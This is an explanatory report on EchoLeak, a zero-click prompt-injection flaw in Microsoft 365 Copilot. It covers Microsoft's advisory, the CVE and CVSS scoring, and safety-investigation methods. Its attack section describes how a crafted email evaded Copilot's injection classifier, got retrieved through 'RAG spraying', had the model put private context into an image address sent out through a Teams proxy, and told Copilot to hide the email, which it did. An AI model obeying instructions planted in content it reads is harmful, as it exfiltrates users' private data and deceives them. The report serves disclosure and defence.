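# The EchoLeak data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, written as a security advisory and as a safety investigation report

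## What happened in the EchoLeak incident?

EchoLeak was a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software. An outsider could use it to collect private data from an employee's Copilot session by sending the employee one email, which the employee did not have to open. Aim Labs, the research department of the security start-up Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft repaired it on its own servers before the two companies made it public on 11 June 2025. Its identifier in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. No one is known to have stolen data with it.

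Most public knowledge of the attack comes from Aim Labs, which found it. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), by Aim Labs head Itay Ravia, describes the whole attack chain.

### Copilot and indirect prompt injection

Copilot works inside Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. It answers users' questions and requests with the help of a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Ravia. By itself, such a model has no information about a company's projects or an employee's calendar, so Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. According to Microsoft's training material, Copilot draws this content from emails, chats, documents and meetings,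 and checks the model's response before returning it to the app. Copilot can access only what the user already has permission to see.

That permission rule keeps one employee's files away from another, but it does little against a message from outside, because users have permission to see every email in their inbox, whoever sent it. An outsider who cannot log in to Copilot can therefore still send text to its model by emailing a user.

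In indirect prompt injection, an AI system reads content that contains hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. Microsoft (2025), in a public explanation of its defences, traces the problem to how these systems join the user's instruction and outside text into one input, so that the model may mistake part of the outside text for an instruction. The user is the victim in such a case, as in Microsoft's example elsewhere of a well-meaning person who asks for a summary of an email prepared by a malicious third party. *EchoLeak*, a George Washington University case study (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), compares this with older attacks on databases. A database can reject input that does not have the expected form, but ordinary prose has no fixed form to check.

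An injection by itself may do no harm, and Microsoft counts it as a vulnerability only where it has some security consequence. To steal data, the attacker also needs a way to get the data out, and an image can provide one. A browser displays an image by requesting it from a web address, which can contain extra text that whoever runs the server at that address can read. If a model writes an answer containing an image whose address includes, say, the price in a confidential contract, the browser sends the price to that server when it tries to display the image. Microsoft lists this among the known routes for stealing data from AI assistants and notes that it requires no action from the user.

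### From the email to the leak

The attacker in Aim's scenario has no account in the victim's organisation and no help from inside, and can only send email. Reddy and Gujral specify that the victim is an employee who has Copilot and uses it at least occasionally.

Microsoft used a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injections and stop them before the model could read them. Aim's researchers got past it by wording the email's instructions as if they were for the human recipient, without mentioning AI or assistants. The email then stayed in the mailbox like any other.

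Nothing more happened until the user asked Copilot a question to which the email seemed relevant, and the attacker could not predict that question. Ravia explains the difficulty using a common design for retrieval systems, in which software represents each piece of text as a point in an abstract space, places texts with similar meanings close together, and fetches those nearest to the question. An email about one subject occupies one point, and few questions will land near it. Aim therefore wrote a long email with many sections. Each section was written as a guide to an everyday workplace matter, such as the induction of new staff or leave of absence, and each contained the same instructions. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying", where RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation. He acknowledges that Aim did not know how Copilot's retrieval engine worked. He reports that the method brought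 up the email for questions on various topics, but he gives no success rate.

Suppose an employee asks Copilot how to apply for leave. Copilot fetches the outsider's email, perhaps along with the company's real policy, and the model follows the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and write it into a web address. The context is everything in the model's input at that moment. Ravia lists the whole chat history, whatever Copilot has fetched from the organisation's data, and details loaded at the start, such as the user's and organisation's names. Aim coined the phrase "LLM scope violation" for this step, in which untrusted text from outside leads the model to draw on trusted data without the user's consent.

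Accounts differ on how much data was at risk. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported that the vulnerable data could include everything Copilot can access. Ravia limits the leak to data in the model's context, and his description of the attack supports only this narrower claim. He does not show that the email could extract data from a folder that Copilot could access but no conversation had touched. Still, the context of a working day's conversation with an office assistant may include a good deal that a company would want to keep private.

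The model's answer now contained the private data, but the attack still had to get that data out of the organisation. Copilot removes links to outside websites from its answers before the user sees them. However, the model formats its answers in a notation that allows several ways of writing a link, and the filter missed some of them. Aim used one of these to build a first version of the attack, which showed the user a link and relied on them to click it. The researchers then replaced the link with an image, which got past the filter in the same way and which the browser would try to load automatically.

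The last barrier was in the browser. The Copilot web page has an allow-list of domains from which it may load content such as images, and the attacker's server was not on it. Most of the entries were Microsoft's own services, and Aim looked for one that would pass a request to an outside address. It found a candidate in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but the victim would first have had to accept an invitation to a site they had never heard of. Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, did not require an invitation. It includes a service that retrieves and stores outside images for link previews, according to a Microsoft employee whose comment appears in SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The browser requested the image from this service, as the allow-list permitted. The service then requested it from the attacker's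 server, using an address that contained the private data.

Copilot can name the sources behind an answer, which might have given the user a clue, but Aim's email included an instruction not to mention the email, and Copilot complied. Reddy and Gujral add that the victim would have seen only what looked like a broken image or link. This is a plausible inference, but they worked entirely from public material and did not run the attack.

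### What "zero-click" means here

Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" when it works without the victim doing anything with the attacker's message, such as opening it or clicking a link in it. EchoLeak meets that definition, but some coverage went further and gave the impression that the victim need not do anything at all. Goldman (2025), in the Fortune article *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, relays an explanation from Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and chief technology officer, that Copilot finds the instructions while scanning the user's emails in the background. SiliconANGLE (2025) likewise reported that Copilot's automated processing was enough to trigger the attack chain.

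The more detailed accounts do not support this. *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, published by SecurityWeek, says the attack is triggered when the victim asks Copilot about a subject that the email covers. SC Media noted that Aim's demonstration video shows the victim making such a request. This is consistent with Microsoft's description of Copilot, in which a user's prompt starts the fetching of documents. The victim therefore had to use Copilot, though only in the ordinary way. This hardly reduces the danger in an office where people use Copilot every day, but explaining the leak requires knowing that the outsider's text and the private data came together at that point.

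Ravia also presents EchoLeak as the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) saw less novelty in it, calling it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, in which injected instructions make a system read private data and put it into the address of a link. Ravia says that earlier attacks either worked only if the user pointed the chatbot at the malicious material or could extract only very restricted data. Aim claims that an attack on a widely used product without either limitation is new, which is compatible with Willison's point that the techniques were familiar.

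### The dates

Gruss told Goldman that he and his colleagues spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot. Ravia's write-up gives no dates for the report or the repair, so the chronology has to come from Gruss's interview, press reports such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Reddy and Gujral's timeline, and the flaw's public CVE record, which is copied in full in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

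| Date (2025) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| January | Aim Labs finds the flaw and reports it to Microsoft | Stated by Aim; Goldman and Infosecurity Magazine give the same month |
| 9 April | Reservation of the identifier CVE-2025-32711 | Established; GCVE |
| April | Microsoft attempts a first fix | Stated by Aim; Goldman |
| May | Microsoft finds further security problems around the flaw | Stated by Aim; Goldman |
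| May | Microsoft completes the fix on its own servers | Reported by Infosecurity Magazine; Reddy and Gujral give the same month and credit Aim |
| 11 June | Microsoft publishes its advisory and Aim its account | Established; SecurityWeek |

The reservation of an identifier on 9 April is consistent with Gruss's statement that repairs began that month, but does not prove it, because the record does not show when Microsoft assigned the identifier to this flaw. The length of the repair is also uncertain. Gruss put it at five months, the interval from the report in January to publication in June. If Microsoft finished in May, the flaw stayed open for closer to four months after the report. None of these accounts gives the day of the report or the final fix, so the interval cannot be calculated more exactly.

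Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, the company could fix the flaw itself. Its advisory told customers they had nothing to install or change.

### Was anyone harmed?

Microsoft says no customers were affected. In a statement to Fortune, a spokesperson thanked Aim for reporting the problem "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted". SC Media reported that Microsoft's advisory said no one had exploited the flaw in the wild, meaning outside research. SiliconANGLE reported a more cautious version, that Microsoft had found no evidence of exploitation. How much that finding shows depends on how thoroughly Microsoft searched, and in these statements the company did not explain which records it examined or how far back it looked.

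Other sources agree with Microsoft. Ravia writes that Aim is not aware of any affected customers, and elsewhere in the same piece he cites Microsoft's assurance. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence that anyone had targeted a customer. In an entry dated 14 June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" in the CVE record. These sources add limited support because none describes its own search of Copilot's traffic, and Microsoft, which runs the service, was by far the best placed to do one. The lack of customer complaints is also weak evidence that no one was attacked. If the attack worked as Aim describes, the victim would have received an answer that did not mention the email, and would have had little reason to complain.

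Even so, there is no positive sign of a theft. No victim has come forward, and no stolen data has surfaced. On the public evidence, EchoLeak was a flaw that researchers demonstrated and a near miss, meaning an event that could have done serious harm but is not known to have done any. The evidence does not support calling it a data breach. Microsoft may well be right that no data ever leaked, but outsiders cannot check this.

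The estimate of how many organisations were exposed also comes from only one party. Gruss said that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk until recently. Ravia went further and wrote that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. These statements are in tension, because Gruss's reference to a default configuration suggests that a different one might have been safer. It is not known when the exposure began. Aim found the flaw in January 2025, but an attacker could in principle have found it earlier.

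The technical account also needs some care because Aim Security, its main source, had a commercial reason to present the flaw as new, grave and common to many AI systems. Aim sells defences against attacks of this kind, and Ravia's article ends by recommending the company's own product. Aim is unlikely to have invented the flaw, since Microsoft accepted the report, rated the problem critical and changed its product, and a vendor has little to gain from confirming a weakness that does not exist. Microsoft confirmed that an outsider could use injected instructions to obtain information from Copilot, but it has not publicly described the attack chain step by step. Aim is the source for the individual bypasses and the order in which they worked, with some support from Microsoft's general statements about image addresses and a Microsoft employee's description of the Teams service.

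Reddy and Gujral's study does not independently confirm the facts, although neither author has any part in either company. They cite Aim for each step of the chain and state that they reproduced nothing. They wrote some two months after publication, when Microsoft had already closed the flaw and nobody could have repeated the attack on the live service. Their own contribution is the analysis of defences.

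Microsoft described the flaw in a security advisory, a vendor's short, structured notice of what a vulnerability affects, how severe it is, what to do about it and who found it. No safety investigation report on EchoLeak is known. Such a report is a long account of an accident or near miss, written to prevent another one rather than to assign blame or liability.

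## What does the security advisory say about it?

Microsoft issued two short documents about EchoLeak on 11 June 2025. The advisory is a page in the Security Update Guide, where Microsoft lists flaws in its products. The CVE record is the public, machine-readable entry for CVE-2025-32711, which other databases copy. Microsoft wrote this record too, because the CVE Program lets large vendors assign identifiers to flaws in their own products and write the records.

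### The description, the version and the fix

The record describes the flaw in one sentence, as "Ai command injection in M365 Copilot" that "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network". The description is meant to distinguish one flaw from another, and Microsoft writes it to a pattern. *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), an entry by the security firm STAR Labs on a later Copilot flaw, reproduces a description with the same parts in the same order: the weakness, the product, the attacker, the effect and the route. Readers can tell from the EchoLeak sentence that the attacker needed no account and could work remotely. It does not mention email, document retrieval or images, so nobody could work out from it how the data left the organisation.

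The next field is for the affected version. With installed software, an administrator compares this version with the one on the company's machines. GCVE's copy of the EchoLeak record lists Copilot as vulnerable from version "-" onwards and gives no version at which the vulnerability ended. Customers use whatever version of Copilot Microsoft is running that day, so they have no number to compare.

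Microsoft states in the advisory that it has "fully mitigated" the flaw, that users have nothing to do, and that it published the CVE for transparency, according to the copy kept by exploitDog, a Russian-language vulnerability database. *Microsoft security update summary's for June 2025* (TripleHelix, 2025), a forum moderator's repost of Microsoft's notices, lists "Customer action required: No". Two other details indicate less directly that the flaw is closed. Microsoft gave it the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", which it attaches to cloud flaws that require nothing of the customer, and the severity rating contains a code for an official fix.

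The advisory omits the date of the fix and what Microsoft changed. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it was adding further layers of defence, but the advisory omits this too. The extra work need not contradict "fully mitigated", which may cover only the attack that Aim reported, with the added layers meant for similar attacks. But a customer reading only the advisory would not know that more work was under way.

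The format was made for software that people install, and databases that process the record automatically can give wrong information about a hosted service. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025), another database entry, advises readers to check that they have the Copilot version released in May 2025 or later, although users of a hosted service can't choose their version. A page generated with OpenCVE, a tool for tracking vulnerabilities, has the line "No vendor fix or workaround currently provided", although Microsoft had repaired the flaw before either database could have listed it.

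### Who gets the credit

Press accounts credit Aim Labs with finding EchoLeak. The acknowledgements on Microsoft's advisory page, which readers have quoted online, name both Aim Labs and a researcher called Arantes, listed as "with Microsoft". The Positive Technologies entry is consistent with this, crediting "Es7Evam" (Arantes's online handle) and one other.

Neither page explains what Arantes did. Arantes, a Microsoft employee, may have found the flaw independently of Aim, or may have found some of the further problems that Aim says came to light during the repair in May. In the first case, Microsoft's own testing would have found the same flaw as an outside firm, which would matter to anyone studying how the company detects such flaws.

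The CVE record credits nobody, because Microsoft did not use the optional credits field. For nearly eight weeks, the record's only reference was Microsoft's own advisory. GCVE's copy shows that on 4 August 2025 the CVE Program, not Microsoft, added a link to Aim's account of the attack. Before then, a reader who started from the record would have had to search elsewhere to learn how EchoLeak worked.

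Credit matters to researchers because it is part of what they receive for keeping a flaw private while the vendor fixes it. Microsoft (2026) described this exchange when it objected to the public release of several flaws without warning. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, researchers report a flaw to the vendor first and withhold the details, and in return Microsoft makes sure they are paid and publicly acknowledged. Microsoft also runs a recognition programme and keeps a separate list of acknowledgements for flaws in online services.

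A named credit is evidence of skill that an employer or client can check, and people in the security industry do follow the names. *June Patch Tuesday digs into 67 bugs*, a review of Microsoft's monthly fixes by the security company Sophos, notes the return of a finder known as "zcgonvh's cat Vanilla", who had first appeared the month before. The credit was also good advertising for Aim, and more credible than most because it came from Microsoft, whose own product had failed.

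### The weakness class

The record also places EchoLeak in a class of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the non-profit MITRE's catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. People use these classes to count similar flaws across products and to look up known remedies. According to the change history in OpenCVE, Microsoft switched on 20 February 2026 from its first choice, CWE-77 (command injection), to CWE-74, the broader class of injection flaws that includes it. CWE-74 covers programs that pass output to another component without neutralising "special elements", meaning characters or sequences that the other component would treat as commands.

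This class describes EchoLeak only loosely. Aim's email gave its instructions in ordinary sentences, apparently meant for a human reader, so the start of the attack contained no special element to neutralise. The class better fits a later step, in which the model's answer contained link notation that got past a filter and the browser acted on it. Microsoft may have had that step in mind when it changed the class, but the record contains no reason for the change.

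MITRE already had a more specific class, *CWE-1427*, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", which it added to its catalogue on 19 November 2024, about two months before Aim found the flaw and almost seven months before the advisory. The class covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that the model cannot distinguish from the developer's instructions, and its entry mentions retrieval-augmented generation as one way untrusted text can get in. GCVE's *CWE-1427* includes a GitLab record from February 2025 for a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's task tracker. By November 2026, CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listed 29 vulnerabilities in the class.

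Despite its name, CWE-1427 is not clearly the class Microsoft should have used. MITRE advises that a different class might be needed when a product builds prompts from third-party sources it should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". EchoLeak was such a case, but the guidance does not specify which class to use instead. CWE-1427 would still have fitted better than either of the classes Microsoft chose, because it places the problem in the input to a language model and has the level of detail that MITRE prefers for recording root causes. Anyone who counts prompt injections by searching for CWE-1427 will miss EchoLeak, one of the best-known cases.

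### How 9.3 became 7.5

The most widely repeated item in the record is the severity score, 9.3 out of 10. It comes from version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security response teams. A scorer rates eight properties of a flaw, each rating has a fixed numerical weight, and a formula combines the weights into a score. The ratings appear beside the score as a string of letters called the vector, so others can check the result.

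The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a government catalogue that adds its own analysis to CVE records, gives EchoLeak a separate score of 7.5. Its ratings match Microsoft's on six of the eight properties. The table shows the weights in brackets; scope has none because it determines which formula applies.

| Property | What the scorer asks | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How remote can the attacker be? | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
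| Attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions beyond the attacker's control? | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| Privileges required | Does the attacker need an account? | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| User interaction | Must another person take part? | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Scope | Does the harm reach beyond the vulnerable component's security authority? | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | How serious is the loss of secrecy? | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
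| Integrity | How far can the attacker alter data? | Low (0.22) | None (0) |
| Availability | How far can the attacker stop the service? | None (0) | None (0) |

The formulas are in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. The first four ratings produce a sub-score for how easy the attack is, which is the same for both scorers:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The three ratings for harm combine into a single number. With Microsoft's ratings this is:

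Combined harm = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

Because Microsoft rated scope as changed, the longer of the two impact formulas applies, and the final sum gets an extra 8 per cent:

Impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717

Base score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.293

CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth, which makes 9.3. NVD's ratings lead to a shorter calculation. With no loss of integrity, the combined harm is just 0.56, and with scope unchanged the impact is a simple multiple of it:

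Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

Base score = 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482

That rounds up to 7.5. Changing one rating at a time shows how much each disagreement contributes.

| Scope | Integrity | Impact | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | 3.595 | 7.5 (NVD) |
| Unchanged | Low | 4.217 | 8.2 |
| Changed | None | 3.993 | 8.6 |
| Changed | Low | 4.717 | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

Scope therefore accounts for 1.1 points of the gap and integrity for 0.7. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* rates scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as "high" and scores from 9.0 as "critical", so EchoLeak is critical only with both of Microsoft's choices. Microsoft gave the higher score even though a vendor has an obvious motive to score its own flaws low.

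Microsoft has not explained its "low" integrity rating. FIRST reserves that rating for cases where the attacker can alter some data but has little control over the result or causes no serious effect. Perhaps Microsoft had Copilot's answer in mind, since the attacker's email added an image to the answer and kept its own name out of it.

### The letter for the trust boundary

The disagreement on scope is about what most people would consider the main issue. FIRST defines scope in terms of a security authority, a mechanism such as an application or operating system that controls who may use what. Scope changes when a flaw in a component under one authority harms something under another. FIRST informally describes this as harm that breaches a trust boundary.

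There is a case for each rating. Copilot draws on mail, documents and chats in Outlook, SharePoint and Teams, which people also use without Copilot and which have their own access controls. FIRST counts a database as part of an application's scope when no other application uses it, which is plainly not true of a company's mailboxes. This favours "changed". But Copilot fetched nothing outside the user's own Microsoft 365 permissions, so someone who regards those permissions as a single security authority will choose "unchanged". Microsoft's choice of "changed" seems more natural because private data ended up on a stranger's server, but the definition does not settle the question.

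NVD's entry for EchoLeak does not explain its rating. In an audit of other vulnerabilities, an NVD analyst rated scope as unchanged with the comment "No identification of security boundaries being crossed". If NVD applied the same rule to EchoLeak, Microsoft's one-sentence description may have lowered the score because it was too brief to mention a boundary. This is a guess, but it fits the change log on the tracking site CVEfeed, which dates NVD's rating to 10 July 2025, when the record did not yet link to Aim's account.

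Microsoft's ratings of Copilot flaws vary too. The flaw in STAR Labs' October 2025 entry has exactly the same vector as EchoLeak. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24307* (2026) covers another Copilot leak, from January 2026, whose vector lists scope as unchanged and integrity as unaffected, for a score of 7.5. The two flaws may well differ in ways that justify the different ratings, but their one-sentence descriptions don't show how.

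Aim's "LLM scope violation" happens inside the model's input, where a stranger's email and the user's private data sit side by side. The problem was that no authority kept the two apart there. The CVSS scope rating concerns which authority controls access to which component, so neither rating describes the boundary Aim was writing about, and the shared word "scope" is a coincidence. CVSS scope is a single letter in the vector, C or U, and the two organisations that scored EchoLeak chose differently. In version 4.0, described in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, FIRST replaced scope with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and to other systems. Both EchoLeak scores use the older version.

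### Where both scorers agree

The "none" rating that both Microsoft and NVD give for user interaction is also open to doubt. FIRST uses that rating only when an attack works without anyone but the attacker taking part in any way. Although EchoLeak is called "zero-click", it needed the victim to ask Copilot a relevant question. On a strict reading, the rating should have been "required", which lowers the metric's weight from 0.85 to 0.62. Microsoft's score would then have been 8.2 and NVD's 6.5, which is "medium".

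The attack complexity rating does not count the victim's question either, because FIRST excludes user interaction from that rating to avoid counting it twice. The vector therefore does not show that the attack depended on the victim asking a question.

Microsoft also scored EchoLeak as a single flaw, although Aim had to get past a classifier, a link filter and the browser's allow-list, one after another. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* recommends that anyone scoring a chain of vulnerabilities also list each one with its own score. Microsoft published only one vector. It may not have considered the separate bypasses to be vulnerabilities in their own right, which is a defensible view, but as a result the record doesn't indicate how many defences failed. NVD's vector is the same one the guide uses for a web server that reveals its administrator's password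 in reply to a single crafted request, though the two attacks have very little else in common.

Microsoft's vector ends with three codes for circumstances that change over time, which say that exploit code is unproven, an official fix exists, and the flaw is confirmed. Their weights are 0.91, 0.95 and 1, and multiplying 9.3 by all three gives 8.04, which rounds up to 8.1. The record does not show this lower score, though STAR Labs lists it for the later flaw with the same vector. Microsoft chose "unproven" even though Aim had carried out the attack, presumably meaning that no working code was public.

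A base score measures how severe a flaw is in itself. FIRST advises organisations not to judge risk by this score alone, because risk also depends on their exposure and on who might attack them.

### Labels for deciding what to patch first

The US agency CISA adds three labels to CVE records to help organisations decide which flaws to deal with first. For EchoLeak, GCVE shows exploitation as "none", automatable as "yes" and technical impact as "total". "None" means CISA had no evidence of attacks and knew of no public demonstration code. "Yes" means an attacker could automate every step from choosing targets to carrying out the attack, which seems fair for an attack delivered by email.

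"Total" is the label for flaws that give an attacker full control of the software or all the information on the affected system. According to the history in OpenCVE, CISA first labelled the flaw "partial" on 11 June and had changed this to "total" by 14 June without recording a reason. "Partial" seems more accurate, because Aim's account only supports the loss of what was in the model's context at the time.

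Databases also list a forecast from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which CVEfeed defines as a daily estimate of the probability that exploitation activity will be observed within 30 days. EchoLeak's estimate was 0.14 per cent in mid-July 2025. OpenCVE later showed 11.3 per cent, and GCVE lists 7.17 per cent for 16 November 2026, which is higher than the estimates for about 94 per cent of the vulnerabilities in the system. Microsoft had fixed the vulnerability about 18 months before that date.

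EPSS predicts attempts to exploit a vulnerability, including attempts that can no longer succeed, so its 7 per cent figure was not a Copilot user's chance of falling victim to EchoLeak that month. It is a statistical model that works from signs such as published exploit code and public attention, which can keep accumulating after a vendor has repaired its servers. It is unclear what drove EchoLeak's figure up. CVEfeed listed four public code repositories in August 2025 as containing exploits for it, but two of them are bulk collections linked to more than 800 vulnerabilities each, so the count is weak evidence of real interest. A late rise in the forecast can be a useful warning for installed software, where many customers may still be running the old version, but in this case there was no old version left to attack.

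### Why publish a notice that nobody can act on?

Until 2024, Microsoft probably would not have issued a CVE for EchoLeak. Cloud providers generally didn't disclose flaws in their services unless customers had to do something, because they thought customers otherwise had no need to know. In June 2024, Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* announced that the company would issue CVEs for critical cloud vulnerabilities whether or not customers needed to act. A recent change in the CVE Program's rules had encouraged this. Under the new rules, a vendor should publish a vulnerability if it could cause significant harm, or if it requires action or risk assessment by others. Microsoft emphasized the "or", which makes the potential for significant harm enough on its own. However, the rule is a recommendation, not a requirement, and Microsoft's promise covers only flaws that it rates critical.

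Microsoft also expected that some customers would not want to spend time on such notices, so it added a column to the Security Update Guide for filtering them out. Others leave such notices out of their statistics. The EchoLeak advisory appeared the day after Patch Tuesday, the monthly release of fixes, and Sophos excluded it from its June figures. Sophos also excluded a flaw in Microsoft's Power Automate that scored 9.8, which Microsoft had fixed before the release. It therefore counted no June vulnerabilities scoring 9.0 or more, and it mentioned the two exceptions in a footnote.

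The notice is still useful because in it Microsoft publicly confirms that the flaw existed and was serious, which a company could otherwise leave to a researcher's blog post and a spokesperson's reply. It also provides a shared identifier, so customers can connect Aim's write-up, the press coverage and Microsoft's statement, and ask Microsoft about that specific flaw. But the notice contains very little that would serve Microsoft's more ambitious stated aim of helping the company and its partners "learn and improve". Even the risk assessment mentioned in the CVE rule would be hard to carry out, because the notice omits when the exposure began and what traces an attack would have left in a customer's mail or logs. A customer would need both to find out whether it had lost data.

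## What is a safety investigation report?

A safety investigation report is for the people who design, run and regulate a system, and who need to know why it failed so they can prevent another failure. People read a security advisory to find out whether they have to do anything. The model for safety investigation reports comes from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the aviation rules in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. European rules for rail and marine accidents are similar.

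### Prevention without blame

Under the current edition of ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. ICAO first adopted the annex in April 1951, and the amendment history in an older edition, ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2001), suggests that it took decades to separate investigation from blame. A December 1975 revision dealt with the objective of an investigation, but ICAO didn't add a provision to keep legal or administrative proceedings about blame separate from the investigation until March 1994.

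The separation makes it easier to learn the facts, because a witness who expects to be sued or fired has good reason to keep quiet. It also changes which facts are worth looking for, because an investigator has to ask why a duty was so easy to break, while a court can stop once it has found who broke it. An investigator may still conclude that a pilot skipped a check or that an airline trained its crews badly, but other people decide whether the pilot keeps a licence or the airline pays damages.

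Each state must also have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA). A regulator would be poorly placed to find out whether its own decisions were among the causes of an accident. In the United States this authority is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also investigates serious accidents on railways, at sea and in pipelines. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. It invites the airline, the manufacturer and others with technical knowledge to help gather the facts, but its own staff write the analysis and its board members vote on the probable cause.

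### Facts first, then analysis

ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020) sets out the five parts of a final report in order. The title and synopsis come first, followed by the factual information, including any conflicting evidence. The analysis then discusses what the facts mean. The conclusions list the findings and the causes or contributing factors. A contributing factor is a condition or decision that made the event more likely or worse, whether or not it was enough to cause the event by itself. The safety recommendations come last. Because the facts are kept separate from the analysis, a reader who doubts a conclusion can check the facts behind it.

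The people under examination see the draft before the public does. The investigating state sends it to the other states involved, and through them to the airline and the aircraft's makers, who normally have 30 days to comment. If a state's comments persuade the investigators, they change the text. Otherwise, the state can have its technical objections printed at the back of the report.

ICAO asks for the final report to be published within twelve months if possible, and otherwise for a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. Its manual cites a review of 1,157 fatal accidents to larger aircraft between 1990 and 2016. Of the final reports that became public, a quarter appeared within one year, 65 per cent within two and 94 per cent within four.

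Annex 13 covers incidents as well as accidents, so an investigation can begin even if nobody was harmed. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) similarly advises companies to include near misses when they decide which incidents to investigate. The lack of a known victim would therefore not be a reason to rule out investigating EchoLeak.

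### From the sequence of events to the conditions behind it

Investigators first collect physical and documentary evidence, such as wreckage, flight recorders and maintenance records, and conduct interviews. In a major case, the investigator-in-charge divides the work among specialist groups, and ICAO tells each group to record every relevant fact, even one that seems to have no bearing on its findings. Investigators use this material to reconstruct the sequence of events, then look for the safeguards that should have interrupted it.

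Comair Flight 5191 is a well-studied example. In August 2006 its crew had clearance to take off from runway 22 at Lexington, Kentucky, but turned onto runway 26, which was too short for their aircraft. Forty-nine of the 50 people on board died. Nothing was wrong with the aircraft. Several safeguards should have caught the mistake, including the airport's signs, a comparison of the compass with the runway heading, and the controller in the tower.

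The European Union's *Directive 2009/18/EC* (2009), which covers marine accidents, calls such gaps "missing or inadequate defences". The defences may be material, functional, symbolic or procedural. Under that scheme, the signs at Lexington were a symbolic defence and the compass check was a procedural one, and Comair had no set procedure for the check.

A list of failed defences doesn't explain why they failed, so a European format for railway reports, *Principal content of accident and incident investigation report*, divides causes into three layers. Direct causes include people's actions and the state of the equipment. Underlying causes involve skills, procedures and maintenance. Root causes involve regulation and how the organisation manages safety.

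Many investigators now describe these layers in terms from the British psychologist James Reason. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system, such as a pilot, a nurse or a control-room operator, and its effect is usually immediate. A latent condition is a weakness that designers, managers or regulators created earlier, often for sensible reasons. It can go unnoticed for years until it combines with an active failure and a gap in the defences. At Lexington, the turn onto the wrong runway was an active failure. One latent condition was the tower's staffing, with a single controller doing both the tower and the radar work.

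Reason's distinction affects what people do after the accident. Retraining or dismissing one crew does not help the next crew that meets the same confusing taxiway, but the airport can correct a chart or add a second controller before another crew makes the same mistake. Latent conditions are easy to find, though. Almost every organisation has tight budgets and tired staff, and most have no accident on a given day. An investigator who names a latent condition therefore has to show how it contributed to the accident, or the finding is little more than a general complaint about management.

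### Why each decision made sense at the time

Hindsight makes this harder, because anyone who knows that the aircraft was on runway 26 will see every missed sign as obvious, but the crew did not know. Nancy Leveson (2011), an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), treats accidents in *Engineering a Safer World* as failures of control instead of chains of broken parts and human errors. She had argued in an earlier paper that a good accident model should go beyond blame and help engineers learn about social and organisational causes as well as technical ones.

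Her method for investigations is CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). The analyst starts with the physical events, asks which controls should have prevented them, and works outwards to whoever was responsible for those controls. CAST uses "controller" for any person or organisation that directs part of the system, from a pilot to a national regulator. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, lists what to record for each controller: its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions or omissions, the context, and the mistaken beliefs about the system that led it to act as it did. CAST assumes that nobody comes to work to do a bad job, so a list of what people should have done does not count as an explanation.

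The notes apply this to Flight 5191, using an analysis by Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot and human factors specialist. Four of the controllers appear below.

| Controller | Unsafe action or omission | Mistaken belief | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight crew | Taxied to runway 26 and did not check the heading | They were on runway 22 and their chart was accurate | Darkness, lack of sleep, two runways that looked alike from there |
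| Tower controller | Cleared the take-off while the aircraft stood at the wrong runway | The aircraft had reached runway 22 | One person on two jobs, short of sleep |
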